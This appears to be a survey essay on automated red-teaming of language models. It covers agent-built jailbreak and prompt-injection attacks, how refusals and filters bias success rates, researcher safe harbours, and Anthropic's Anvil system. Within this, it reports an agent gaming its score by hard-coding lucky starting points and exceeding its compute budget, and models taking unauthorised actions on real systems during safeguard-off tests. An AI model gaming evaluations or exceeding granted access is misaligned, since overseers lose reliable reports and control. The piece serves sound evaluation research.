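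*Heads of Security* (2026) used a Claudini loop, driven by GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack its own defence against prompt injection. The agent could read everything about the defence, including its weights, but could not change the test items, the compute budget or the definition of success. The researchers chose one method during development on six test items, then ran it once on 100 separate ones. Those 100 items played no part in the choice, so selection could not inflate the final success rate.

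The *Claudini* percentages also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported up to 40% for the agent's methods and at most 10% for existing ones. An appendix to the later version still gives 40% for the winning method from the first run, but the figure is 75% in the main results. The rates for the older methods rose too, so the final test probably changed. The agents' lead was about 30 points in both versions, but the 80% from the later version is not comparable with the 10% from the earlier one.

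### What the agents contributed

Part of a new method's lead may come from better settings rather than a better idea. Panfilov and colleagues warn that comparison with untuned methods can exaggerate an attack's novelty, but they list no tuned versions of earlier methods in their safety-classifier experiment. They do include tuned versions in a second experiment, in which an agent developed methods for making three small open models produce random strings. This task involves no harmful content, so it isolates the quality of the search. An automatic tuning program tried 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 earlier methods.

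On held-out strings, averaged over five models, the best earlier method had a loss of 3.23 without tuning and 2.51 with it. The agent's two best methods both averaged 1.85, so tuning alone closed about half the gap between the best untuned earlier method and the agent's. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the models used in development, both of the agent's methods did worse than several untuned earlier ones.

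Methods from this experiment also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection that the agent had never attacked. The best method succeeded on 100% of the 50 test items, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. This is good evidence that a method can carry over to a new model and a new task. It is weaker evidence of practical danger, because the injection only had to make the model print a fixed, harmless word, and the researchers supplied each attack as the numerical codes that the model reads. Some of these attacks would turn into different codes if someone typed them as text.

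The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Panfilov and colleagues cut the library to a single method, the best loss that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in development rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and the best loss for an agent based on GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still had the remaining method and internet access. Claude found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one it had. The comparison used random strings and one small model, so it does not show how much the library mattered against the safety classifier.

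Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings. Panfilov and colleagues saw few new ideas and no fundamentally new algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, which come from different developers, independently combined the same two existing methods. The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents by letting them try only complete attacks, whereas a person would also test half-formed ideas. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

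#### Gaming the score

In the first run against the safety classifier, the agent eventually lowered its loss without improving its method. It tried many random starting points and wrote the luckiest into the code, which brought the loss down to 0.60. Later it started each search from the end of the previous one, which brought the loss down to 0.03 but used far more computation than the budget allowed. The best version without these tricks had a loss of 1.19.

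These two tricks and their variants account for about half of the 189 versions. Panfilov and colleagues labelled those versions as gaming and chose their winners from the rest. Testing on held-out requests gives some protection, because a lucky start on one request may not help on another. But anyone who saw only the falling loss would have mistaken the most successful cheating for real progress, so a reader should check whether someone inspected the winning code.

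### Agents that produce prompts or images

Some coding agents don't need the target's weights. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes an agent built at Microsoft that edits a program that produces jailbreak prompts in ordinary language. The program uses a separate language model to generate the prompts, sends them to the targets and collects the verdicts of three judges. The agent keeps an edit only if a combined score rises. The share of successful attempts makes up 60% of that score, and measures of variety and coverage make up the rest. Two full runs cost $116 in model usage fees.

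Each run produced a fixed set of 200 prompts, which Gautam and colleagues sent to eleven models. They developed one set against four mid-level models. The paper's main result is that an average of 40.0% of this set's prompts succeeded on five models that played no part in either run, compared with 23.0% for the strongest of eight existing prompt collections.

Much of the lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, on which the agent's set succeeded with 88% of prompts. That model is a close relative of GPT-4.1, which the agent had used in development. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, and the lead is half as large. On Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, at least one existing collection did better than the agent's set. Gautam and colleagues also sent the existing prompts without adapting them to any target, so the comparison does not test the agent against another adaptive attacker.

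They developed the other set against two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The gain of "up to 16 points" that the abstract reports for such models was on o4-mini, a model used in development. On GPT-5.2, the only well-defended model held out from development, 8.5% of the prompts worked, compared with 1.4% for the best existing collection.

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether the agent does better when it is free to rewrite the program. They ran it for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules. In the later rounds, an average of 46% of attempts succeeded when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite anything. The two freer versions were almost equal in their best single rounds, at 83% and 85%. This suggests that more freedom makes success more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge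 that they tested only one target.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, sets a much narrower task. It gives an agent the code of a defended image classifier and asks for 1,000 slightly altered images that the classifier will mislabel. The agent does not have to find a method that works anywhere else. A program can count the wrong labels, so no judge has to interpret the results. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

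The benchmark contains 51 defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, where they had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the gap is still a reason not to judge an agent by its results on tidy exercises.

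Some attacks failed mainly because the models struggled with old software, rather than because the defence was strong. Carlini and colleagues tested five earlier models, and none could break any of the 16 defences built on an old version of the TensorFlow software library. The models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors.

### Coding agents as a minimum test for defences

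Panfilov and colleagues argue that claims about a new defence's robustness should not be believed until the defence has withstood an attack by a coding agent. They start from the long-standing principle that defences need testing against adaptive attacks. Hiring a skilled person to adapt attacks by hand is expensive, but an agent can do part of that work cheaply. Each *Claudini* run used an ordinary subscription to a coding tool and five data-centre graphics processors.

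Evidence from prompt injection supports the first step of the argument. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an automated adaptive attack. Five of them had kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack got through four of those five but not the fifth, Progent, which shows that a defence can pass an adaptive test.

The case for Claudini in particular does not extend to "every new defence". Its methods use the target's weights to calculate changes to the input. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can get those of an open model, but outside testers lack them for most commercial products. An agent like AutoRISE could test those products, though it searches for different weaknesses. Panfilov and colleagues also attacked few defended targets: one safety classifier and two sizes of Meta-SecAlign.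 *Heads of Security* adds one more. None of these was a complete product with several layers of protection.

An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety. The defence may be strong, but the attack may equally have failed because the library lacked the right idea, the budget was too small or, as with the old TensorFlow code, the agent never got its attack to run. Whoever commissions the test can rule out the last possibility by having the same agent attack a similar defence with a known weakness. If the agent can't break that one either, its failure against the new defence means very little.

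## When the attacking model refuses or is filtered

When researchers ask a language model to write jailbreaks, the model may refuse, the company that hosts it may block the request, or the company may close the account for breaking its rules. The target model is then never tested with those attacks, so the study has no evidence of how it would have responded. Counting these cases as failed attacks may make the target look safer than it is, while leaving them out may limit the results to a milder set of dangers than the study's title suggests.

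### Refusals by the attacker model

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well target models resist attacks over long conversations, reports that in preliminary trials GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. At that rate, twenty attempts per test item would produce only about three actual attacks.

How often the attacker refuses depends on the model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model learned to play both attacker and defender. Llama 3.1 8B refused to attack 25.27% of the time, while the Qwen models did not show this behaviour. The paper's explanation is that Llama's safety training carried over into the attacker's role because both roles used the same parameters.

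Even a 25% refusal rate by the attacker can change a result noticeably. Suppose each real attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and the budget is ten attempts per test item. The target would then fail on about 65% of items. If the attacker refuses 25% of the time and each refusal uses up an attempt, the figure drops to about 54%, although the target is the same.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, a personal experiment on older models, used the harmless task of rewriting 100 risky questions as safe ones. Adding "for AI safety research" to the prompt made two of the four models refuse more often, and a third gave degraded or partial answers. Two teams using the same attacker and test items could therefore lose different parts of their data if they worded their prompts differently.

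An attacking model can refuse without saying so. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the models tested as attackers refused the role, and it describes two patterns with Llama 3.3 70B. Sometimes the model declined outright, and the run stopped, either at the start or partway through a conversation, because the software could not read the reply. At other times the model followed the required format but held a long conversation with the target without attempting a jailbreak.

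The sham attack does more damage to a study because the record looks complete. A count of refusals will not include it, and the judge will correctly score the target as having revealed nothing harmful. Qwen3 235B sometimes behaved similarly in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues.

### Filters and account rules

A provider's content filter can stop an attacking model even when the model itself does not refuse. The filter may flag either the test item in the attacker's instructions or the draft that the attacker writes. The researchers may then receive an error message, an empty reply or a truncated one.

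The timing of a block can also bias the result. If the attacker reads the target's replies, any harmful information in them becomes part of the attacker's next input, which the attacker's provider may block. The filter is then most likely to end the conversations in which the attack is working best. A hosted judge can be blocked in the same way, since it must also read the harmful reply.

Outsiders often cannot tell which safeguard blocked a request. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a moderation tool may have caught the input, the model may have declined, or the user interface may have cut off the answer. A block also does not prove that the request was forbidden; Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that encountering one "does not by itself indicate a violation".

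The same policy forbids jailbreaking Anthropic's products without prior authorisation. It also forbids using them to get around the guardrails of other platforms, which matters to a team that wants Claude to attack another company's model. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit or close the account. The policy permits security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test, but that exception appears in the section on computer and network intrusion. A team planning a jailbreak study should ask for written approval rather than rely on that exception.

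An account suspension cuts the run short, and the order of the test items partly determines what the researchers lose. If they work through one topic at a time, they may lose whole topics, whereas a random order spreads the loss across topics. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. One artist investigating copied images repeatedly lost access to Midjourney without warning or explanation.

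Account rules can also change a study before it begins. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder attacks over offensive or dangerous ones because they are unsure how companies will react. Readers cannot detect this choice from the data, because the dangerous attacks never enter the test set. The evidence comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with such research, so it cannot establish how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether.

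### A worked example

In a hypothetical study with 200 test items, safeguards stop the attacker on 60. It attacks the target on the other 140, and the target fails on 35 of those.

The attack success rate is 25% of the items tried (35 of 140) or 17.5% of all items (35 of 200). Without the blocks, the rate could have been anywhere from 17.5%, if the target had resisted on all 60 blocked items, to 47.5% (95 of 200), if it had failed on all of them. The rate over all 200 items would be 17.5% plus 30% of the target's failure rate on the blocked items, which is unknown.

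Unlike a margin of error, this range would not narrow in a larger study. With 2,000 items and the same proportions, it would still run from 17.5% to 47.5%. Narrowing it requires information about the blocked items.

Reporting 25% as the overall rate assumes that the target would have failed equally often on the blocked items. That would be reasonable if the blocks fell at random, but safeguards concentrate on the most dangerous topics. Suppose 50 of the items concern weapons or cyberattacks, and 40 of the 60 blocks fall on them:

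| Topic | Items | Blocked | Tried | Target failed | Share of items tried | Possible share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 4–84% |
| Everything else | 150 | 20 | 130 | 33 | 25% | 22–35% |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 140 | 35 | 25% | 17.5–47.5% |

The study provides a fair amount of evidence about the milder topics and almost none about the dangerous ones. The ten dangerous items that got through are a poor sample, since they were presumably the ones least likely to trigger the safeguards.

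It is hard to guess whether 25% is too high or too low. The target's developer probably worried about the same topics as the attacker's provider and may have defended them best, which would make 25% too high. But the target may instead be weak on those topics. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, top-scoring replies were more than three times as common for cybercrime as for drugs, so results on one topic are a poor guide to another.

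Sham attacks widen the range of possible failure rates. If the attacker made no real attempt on 28 of the 140 items, the target failed on 35 of the remaining 112, or 31%. Its failure rate over all 200 items could then be as high as 61.5%, if real attacks would have succeeded on the other 88.

Blocks can also change which target looks weaker. Suppose a second target faces the same 200 items, but safeguards stop the attacker on only 20, and the target fails on 40 of the other 180. The first target looks weaker as a share of items tried (25% against 22%), but the second looks weaker as a share of all items (20% against 17.5%). The full range for the second target, 20% to 30%, lies inside the range for the first, so we can't rank the two from these results.

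One remedy is to compare the targets only on items where the attacker's attempts reached both. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses matching to handle a different kind of gap. Not every target had faced every type of attack, so the study's three-way comparisons use 15,652 attempts against each target, on identical test items. Matching makes a comparison fairer, but when safeguards cause the gaps, the items that remain are mostly the milder ones.

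### Working around the gap

#### Leaving topics out

The easiest response is to remove the topics that trigger safeguards. Skye and Eam (2026) did this in a related experiment, described in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that had lost most of its refusals, and told Sol to make Gemma safe again without making it less useful. They left biological and medical questions out of both the development set and the final test "to prevent triggering safeguards".

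The final test had 337 questions, and a language model judged each answer three times. After retraining, verdicts of harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to one, compared with 26 for Google's official release. This is an impressive result for the topics tested, but it provides no evidence about biological weapons, one of the dangers developers guard against most closely. That omission may also hide excessive refusals. The retrained model refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 verdicts, up from none, and the test could not show whether it had also begun to refuse ordinary medical questions.

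Skye and Eam state the omission, so readers can limit the conclusion accordingly. Choosing the topics in advance is also better than deleting items after the attacker has failed on them. If items are deleted afterward, the contents of the test depend on the attacker's safeguards and change when the attacker changes.

#### Choosing another attacker

Researchers can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers, where no outside provider filters its messages or suspends their account. The target's provider can still do both. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used an uncensored open-weight attacker throughout, so that "attacker refusals never confounded the measurement".

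The most willing attacker may not be the most capable. The four open models that Hu and colleagues compared differed widely in how often they succeeded. *ATTCK-R* used only Qwen-3 models as attackers because other models refused too often, yet one model from that family, Qwen3 235B, had been by far the weakest of the four attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues tested. The two studies have different designs, so the *ATTCK-R* attackers may still have been good, but a team that picks an attacker for compliance needs separate evidence that the attacker is skilled.

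Open-weight models can refuse too, as the two Llama models did. Some studies first overcome the attacker's refusals, but the attacker may then no longer behave like the original model. *ADVERSA* built its own attacker to avoid the refusals seen with GPT-4, but that attacker still sometimes refused or drifted from its objective. The paper reports both problems as findings, which helps readers judge how hard the targets were tested.

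Using a second attacker only for the blocked items fills the gaps in the table but makes the total harder to interpret. If the second attacker is weaker, the target model will appear safer on the dangerous topics because a weaker attacker tested it there. The study should report the results for each attacker separately.

#### Asking for approved access

Approval from the provider can preserve both the dangerous topics and a strong attacker, so in principle it costs validity the least. In practice, the published programmes fit jailbreak studies only in part. Some let outsiders attack a model, while others relax a model's safeguards for computer security work:

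| Programme | Who can take part | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Free access to a model with its current filters | Biological questions only; Anthropic must consent before participants publish jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Selected applicants | A place to report biological jailbreaks | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
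| Anthropic's cyber programme | Individuals at the lowest of three tiers; organisations at all tiers | Fewer blocks on security work | Some refusals and blocks remain |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Individuals at the Blue tier; organisations at Blue or Red | Fewer refusals on security work | Blue does not cover some of the newest models |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It gives participants a target model with its filters switched on, but not an attacking model with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* also covers attacks on OpenAI's own model. The companies' broader programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) excludes them from its public safety bounty but accepts prompt injections that reliably hijack an agent. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models, but Anthropic welcomes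 jailbreak reports by email.

The security programmes come closer to what a team needs to run an attacker model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers a Red Team tier for approved organisations, with up to 75 users. OpenAI has a similar tier called Daybreak Red. But both companies use "red teaming" in its older sense of testing computer systems, and their lists of permitted work include penetration testing, malware analysis and exploit development. Neither list mentions writing jailbreaks for language models. A team that wants to use its access to write them should get the provider's agreement first.

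Approval also does not guarantee that safeguards were relaxed during a particular run. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until someone enables them for the workspace or project, and some models need a setting in each request. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses less only under Red. Two studies that name the same attacking model may therefore have used versions that refuse at very different rates.

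The research is also less independent, because the company whose product is under test may decide who gets access, what they may publish and when access ends. Other researchers cannot repeat the work unless they obtain the same approval. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could test its capabilities and safeguards. This gives the public an assessment from outside the company, but it does little to help a university team that wants to check the result.

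### The dispute over access

Longpre and colleagues argue that rules against misuse deter honest researchers more than criminals, who have no reason to obey them. Developers' own testing is no substitute, in their view, because internal teams have conflicts of interest and cannot represent the full range of users. They ask companies for two commitments, which they call safe harbours:

- A legal safe harbour would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow a published disclosure policy. In the United States, companies might otherwise use laws against unauthorised computer access or against bypassing technical protections.
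- A technical safe harbour would protect such researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

Both promises would protect only researchers who meet certain conditions, such as reporting flaws promptly and protecting private data. The legal promise would not cover criminal charges.

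Providers object that attack writing is dual-use, meaning that a prompt that exposes a flaw for a researcher can help someone else exploit it, and a filter cannot determine who will use the text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes a similar argument about computer security, where better models strengthen defence but also bring new risks. On this view, identity checks and record-keeping are reasonable conditions for access. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour, though they think companies can solve it.

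Security workers have complained about broad safeguards. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that defenders need models that do not block legitimate work, and advises organisations to monitor refusal rates. *When guardrails go wrong*, an opinion piece, describes a cyberattack in which the guardrails of closed models obstructed the defence and an open model helped instead. Anthropic has acknowledged that a new guardrail on its Fable model would reject some "benign requests", according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). These cases show that safeguards stop legitimate security work, but they do not measure how often jailbreak researchers have the same problem.

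According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic remove some safeguards when they test their own models' cyber capabilities. Developers can therefore avoid some of the gaps that outside testers face, which strengthens the case for giving outsiders similar access. However, the report also says that models hacked other companies during testing, so removing safeguards calls for secure test environments, which not every outside team will have.

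The disagreement is partly about who decides whether research was done in good faith. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, but companies do not have to adopt it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance advises that a company should not judge good faith alone. Anthropic's security bounty terms reserve "final and sole discretion" over that judgement for the company, a condition that Longpre and colleagues had criticised in 2024.

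A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend researchers, would solve only part of the measurement problem. It would encourage researchers to study dangerous topics and let them finish their runs, but the attacker model could still refuse to write the attacks, and the filter would stay on. In the invented study, all 60 items could remain blocked even under a perfect safe harbour. Getting results for them requires an attacker with adjusted safeguards, which is a larger request and the one most open to the dual-use objection.

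### Reporting blocked attempts

Anthropic has measured how often safeguards block Anvil, its own system for automated jailbreak research. Few outside teams can observe every layer so closely, but any team can keep a record of what it asked for and what came back. A study should report:

- **Planned and actual attempts.** Give both numbers for each target and topic, and list any topics left out in advance, with the reason.
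- **The apparent cause of each block.** Separate the attacker's refusals, filter errors, empty replies and suspensions where possible, and use an "unknown" category where it is not. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of defences, automatically counts empty replies from its targets as refusals. This keeps the data complete but combines the provider's filtering with the model's own behaviour.
- **The effect on the budget.** State whether a blocked attempt used up part of the budget and whether the attacker tried again.
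- **Sham attacks.** Have a person read a random sample of the attempts that the software recorded as normal, and report how many contained no real attack.
- **The attacker's access.** Name the exact model, the access programme and tier, the settings in force and the dates of the run.
- **The range of possible rates.** Give the success rate for items tried and for all items, followed by the lowest and highest rates that the blocked items allow.

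For the invented study, two sentences would cover most of this: "The target failed on 35 of the 140 items we could test (25%). Safeguards stopped our attacker on another 60, including 40 of the 50 items on weapons and cyberattacks, so the rate for all 200 items could be between 17.5% and 47.5%."

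## Testing with safeguards on and off: Anthropic's Anvil

A success rate holds only for the configuration of the target that was tested. The same set of attacks could have three different success rates against the bare model, the model with filters, and the deployed product, which has further layers. At Anthropic, these layers include access controls and offline monitoring, so a member of the public using an attack that gets past the filters in a test might lose their account halfway through.

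Safeguards can change results substantially even when nobody is attacking. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that they lowered Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the safeguards diverted some tasks to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the tasks were diverted. A jailbreak study of such a product has to record which model wrote each reply, or it may attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

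Testing with the filters off shows what the model would do for someone who stole its weights. Deciding whether to release a product requires results with the filters on. Measuring how much protection the filters add requires both kinds of test, with the same attacker and the same test items.

### Safeguards-off access

Government testers can sometimes compare a model's behavior with safeguards on and off. Anthropic has given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute several configurations of its systems, including completely unprotected models, along with prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed. Without an unprotected model as a baseline, a tester who gets no harmful answer cannot tell whether the filter blocked it or the model did not know it. The two institutions found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its filters.

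Testing with safeguards off has its own dangers. In four cybersecurity evaluations run without the usual safeguards, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

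Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK institute, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. A team that gives a model such access should therefore test its containment before a run and keep complete transcripts.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, check both inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework but not instructions for making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

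Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without filters, and 4.4% against the same model with the first generation of filters. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own safety training.

A filter that blocked everything would have an even higher block rate, so a block rate should be reported with a false-refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one request in 2,000. That includes justified refusals, so false refusals are at most 0.05% of the traffic. But this is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about topics near the forbidden ones. A virologist could be refused far more often, and the fall in Fable 5's GPQA score suggests how much filters can interfere with scientific questions.

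In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the later version to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. An attack that worked on seven questions, or on all eight in less detail, would not have counted as a success. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Human testers had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking the system, with one fully successful attack.

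### The design of Anvil

Anthropic presented Anvil, its automated red-teaming system, in November 2026. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical post, describes the system and its results.

Anvil uses Claude as the attacker, running many sessions independently and in parallel against a target model and its filters. Each session adapts its next request to the target's replies. Researchers can also give the sessions some ideas to start from, so part of the skill may come from people, as with the prompted attackers of Hagendorff and colleagues. Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model, so its results also depend on which version of Claude was used.

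Anthropic tested Anvil in three areas, each with its own kind of success:

- In biology, the target has to reveal dangerous information.
- In cybersecurity, the target has to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without setting off the filters.
- In information security, the target has to reveal its hidden reasoning, the working that users are not meant to see.

The cybersecurity tests used four sets of tasks, two of them internal to Anthropic. Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. In the hardest set, ExploitBench V8, a model has to exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages for each of these tasks.

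Anthropic also compared Anvil with its own best earlier system. Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks (95%) and the earlier system on 75 (60%). The earlier system could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifier's scores and for more elaborate searches. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that an outside attacker would not have. The comparison is still fairer than those with human testers, because Anthropic ran both systems and gave them similar budgets.

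### Safeguards on the attacker and on the target

Anvil normally attacks with a Claude model whose own safeguards are off. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions. Of the blocked sessions, 85% ended at the first request, which is about 82% of all sessions at the 97% rate, though the 85% may instead refer to all sessions. Either way, more than four in five sessions ended before the attacker could learn anything from the target and adapt.

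The 97% figure measures how well Claude's safeguards prevent people from using Claude as an attacker, not how well the target resists attack. It is the highest figure in the tests, so it may overstate the usual rate. Still, an outside team with ordinary access could lose most of its study. At a 97% block rate, about 20 of the roughly 649 sessions in Anvil's information-security campaign would have remained.

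This is partly good news for Anthropic, because a criminal with an ordinary account could not easily run something like Anvil on Claude. Claude's safeguards don't stop anyone from using an open-weight model as the attacker instead, but Anvil depends so much on its underlying model that a weaker one would probably find less.

Anthropic also tested the target with its safeguards off and on. Most cybersecurity tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off, and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold, but the two ranges suggest that about tenfold was more typical.

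This second figure measures how much more work the attacker had to do, not how often the safeguards prevented the attack. Safeguards could make every attack take 28 times as many messages and still fail to stop any of them. A task that Anvil never completed with the safeguards on also has no final message count, and leaving such tasks out of the ratio would understate the protection. A useful report would give both the ratio and the share of tasks completed within a fixed budget with the safeguards on and off.

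The protection from a tenfold or 28-fold increase depends on the product around the model. Software can send several thousand messages in a few hours at little cost. On a monitored service, though, each blocked message gives the provider another chance to notice the account and close it, and Anvil's tests did not include this kind of intervention.

### Comparing Anvil with human testers

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that could match or exceed all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks. The goal concerned filters for chemical and biological weapons, and the deadline was January 2027. In October, Anthropic declared the goal met based on the biology results. Setting the goal before making the comparison made it harder to choose a flattering one afterwards. But Anthropic itself judged whether the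 internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", a criterion that leaves room for interpretation.

The human testers were bounty participants in biology and outside experts in the other two areas:

| Area | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: 8 questions on 3 generations of filters (24 pairings) | Best submissions from bounties held between April 20 and September 11, 2026 | More severe jailbreak in 23 pairings, equal in 1, within 24 to 48 hours |
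| Cybersecurity: 6 tasks on 4 model endpoints (24 pairings) | Tried 22 and reported 11 successes, of which 2 met Anthropic's definition | Succeeded in all 24, with first successes after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning | About 2.04 million requests, with the first substantial leak after about 102,200 | About 132,000 requests, with the first substantial leak after 435 |

#### Biology

The 23 wins measure how consistently Anvil did better, but not by how much. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Where no human submission had worked, any jailbreak would have won the pairing for Anvil. The 24 pairings are also not independent, because they use the same eight questions against three generations of related filters, and an attack on one generation may carry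 over to the next.

Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when Anthropic compared equal numbers of requests, so volume alone does not explain the result. Anvil found three universal jailbreaks that outscored the two best human candidates from the latest bounty, both on average and in the worst case. These results depend on how Anthropic graded severity, and Anthropic has noted that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

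The human testers found a wider range of attacks. Anthropic took samples of both sides' attempts and had Claude sort them into 54 types. Thirty types appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and six only in Anvil's. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared types. The median score was 0.65 for the types found only in Anvil's sample and 0.38 for those found only in the human sample. A type missing from a sample may still have occurred elsewhere in the records, and another model might have sorted the attempts differently. Even so, a developer that replaced its bounty with Anvil would probably have missed some of the attacks people found.

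#### Cybersecurity

The experts' success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. They reported 11 successes in 22 pairings, or 50%. Anthropic's review of the records found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic counts a success only if the protected target carries out every step itself. By that definition, the experts had two successes, or 9%.

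Both counts are legitimate, but they measure different things. Anthropic's definition isolates the target's safeguards, which makes sense when the purpose is to improve them. The looser count reflects the position of a real attacker, who does not care which model did which step and can use a helper just as the experts did. However, it does not show whether the protected model contributed anything. Testing the helper alone on the same tasks would settle this. If it completed them, the experts' nine successes would be no evidence against the target. If it could not, the target must have supplied something that its safeguards should perhaps have withheld.

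The same issue arises with Anvil, whose attacker is Claude without safeguards and may be able to do much of the work itself. The definition requires the target to execute every step, but an attacker that had already worked out the solution could include parts of it in its messages. The 24 successes would then still show that the target had performed forbidden actions, but they would overstate how much capability an attacker with a weaker model could get from the target.

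The two sides also may not have had the same rules in mind. Experts who knew that a helper would disqualify their results would presumably not have used one nine times. Asking them to repeat those nine pairings without the helper would be a better test than reclassifying the results afterwards, since some might still succeed. The two pairings they did not try should not count as failures.

#### Hidden reasoning

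According to the outlet's headline, Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests as people. People took 102,200 requests to find their first substantial leak, and Anvil took 435. But how soon a first success comes is partly luck. If every request had a fixed, independent chance of working, these two results would be compatible with a true advantage anywhere from about sixfold to about 9,000-fold. Anvil very probably needs fewer requests than people, but 235 is a poor estimate of the ratio.

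A better indication is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks after as many requests as the experts had needed for one leak. Anvil was faster and covered more tasks, but its most severe leaks were only about as complete as the experts'.

Calling the other side "human" is also imprecise. The experts took just over 27 hours to find their first leak. If this was the same campaign, they were sending about one request per second, which is too fast to type, so they must have been using scripts. In that case, the test compared automation directed by people with automation directed by Claude.

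#### Time, messages, tools and access

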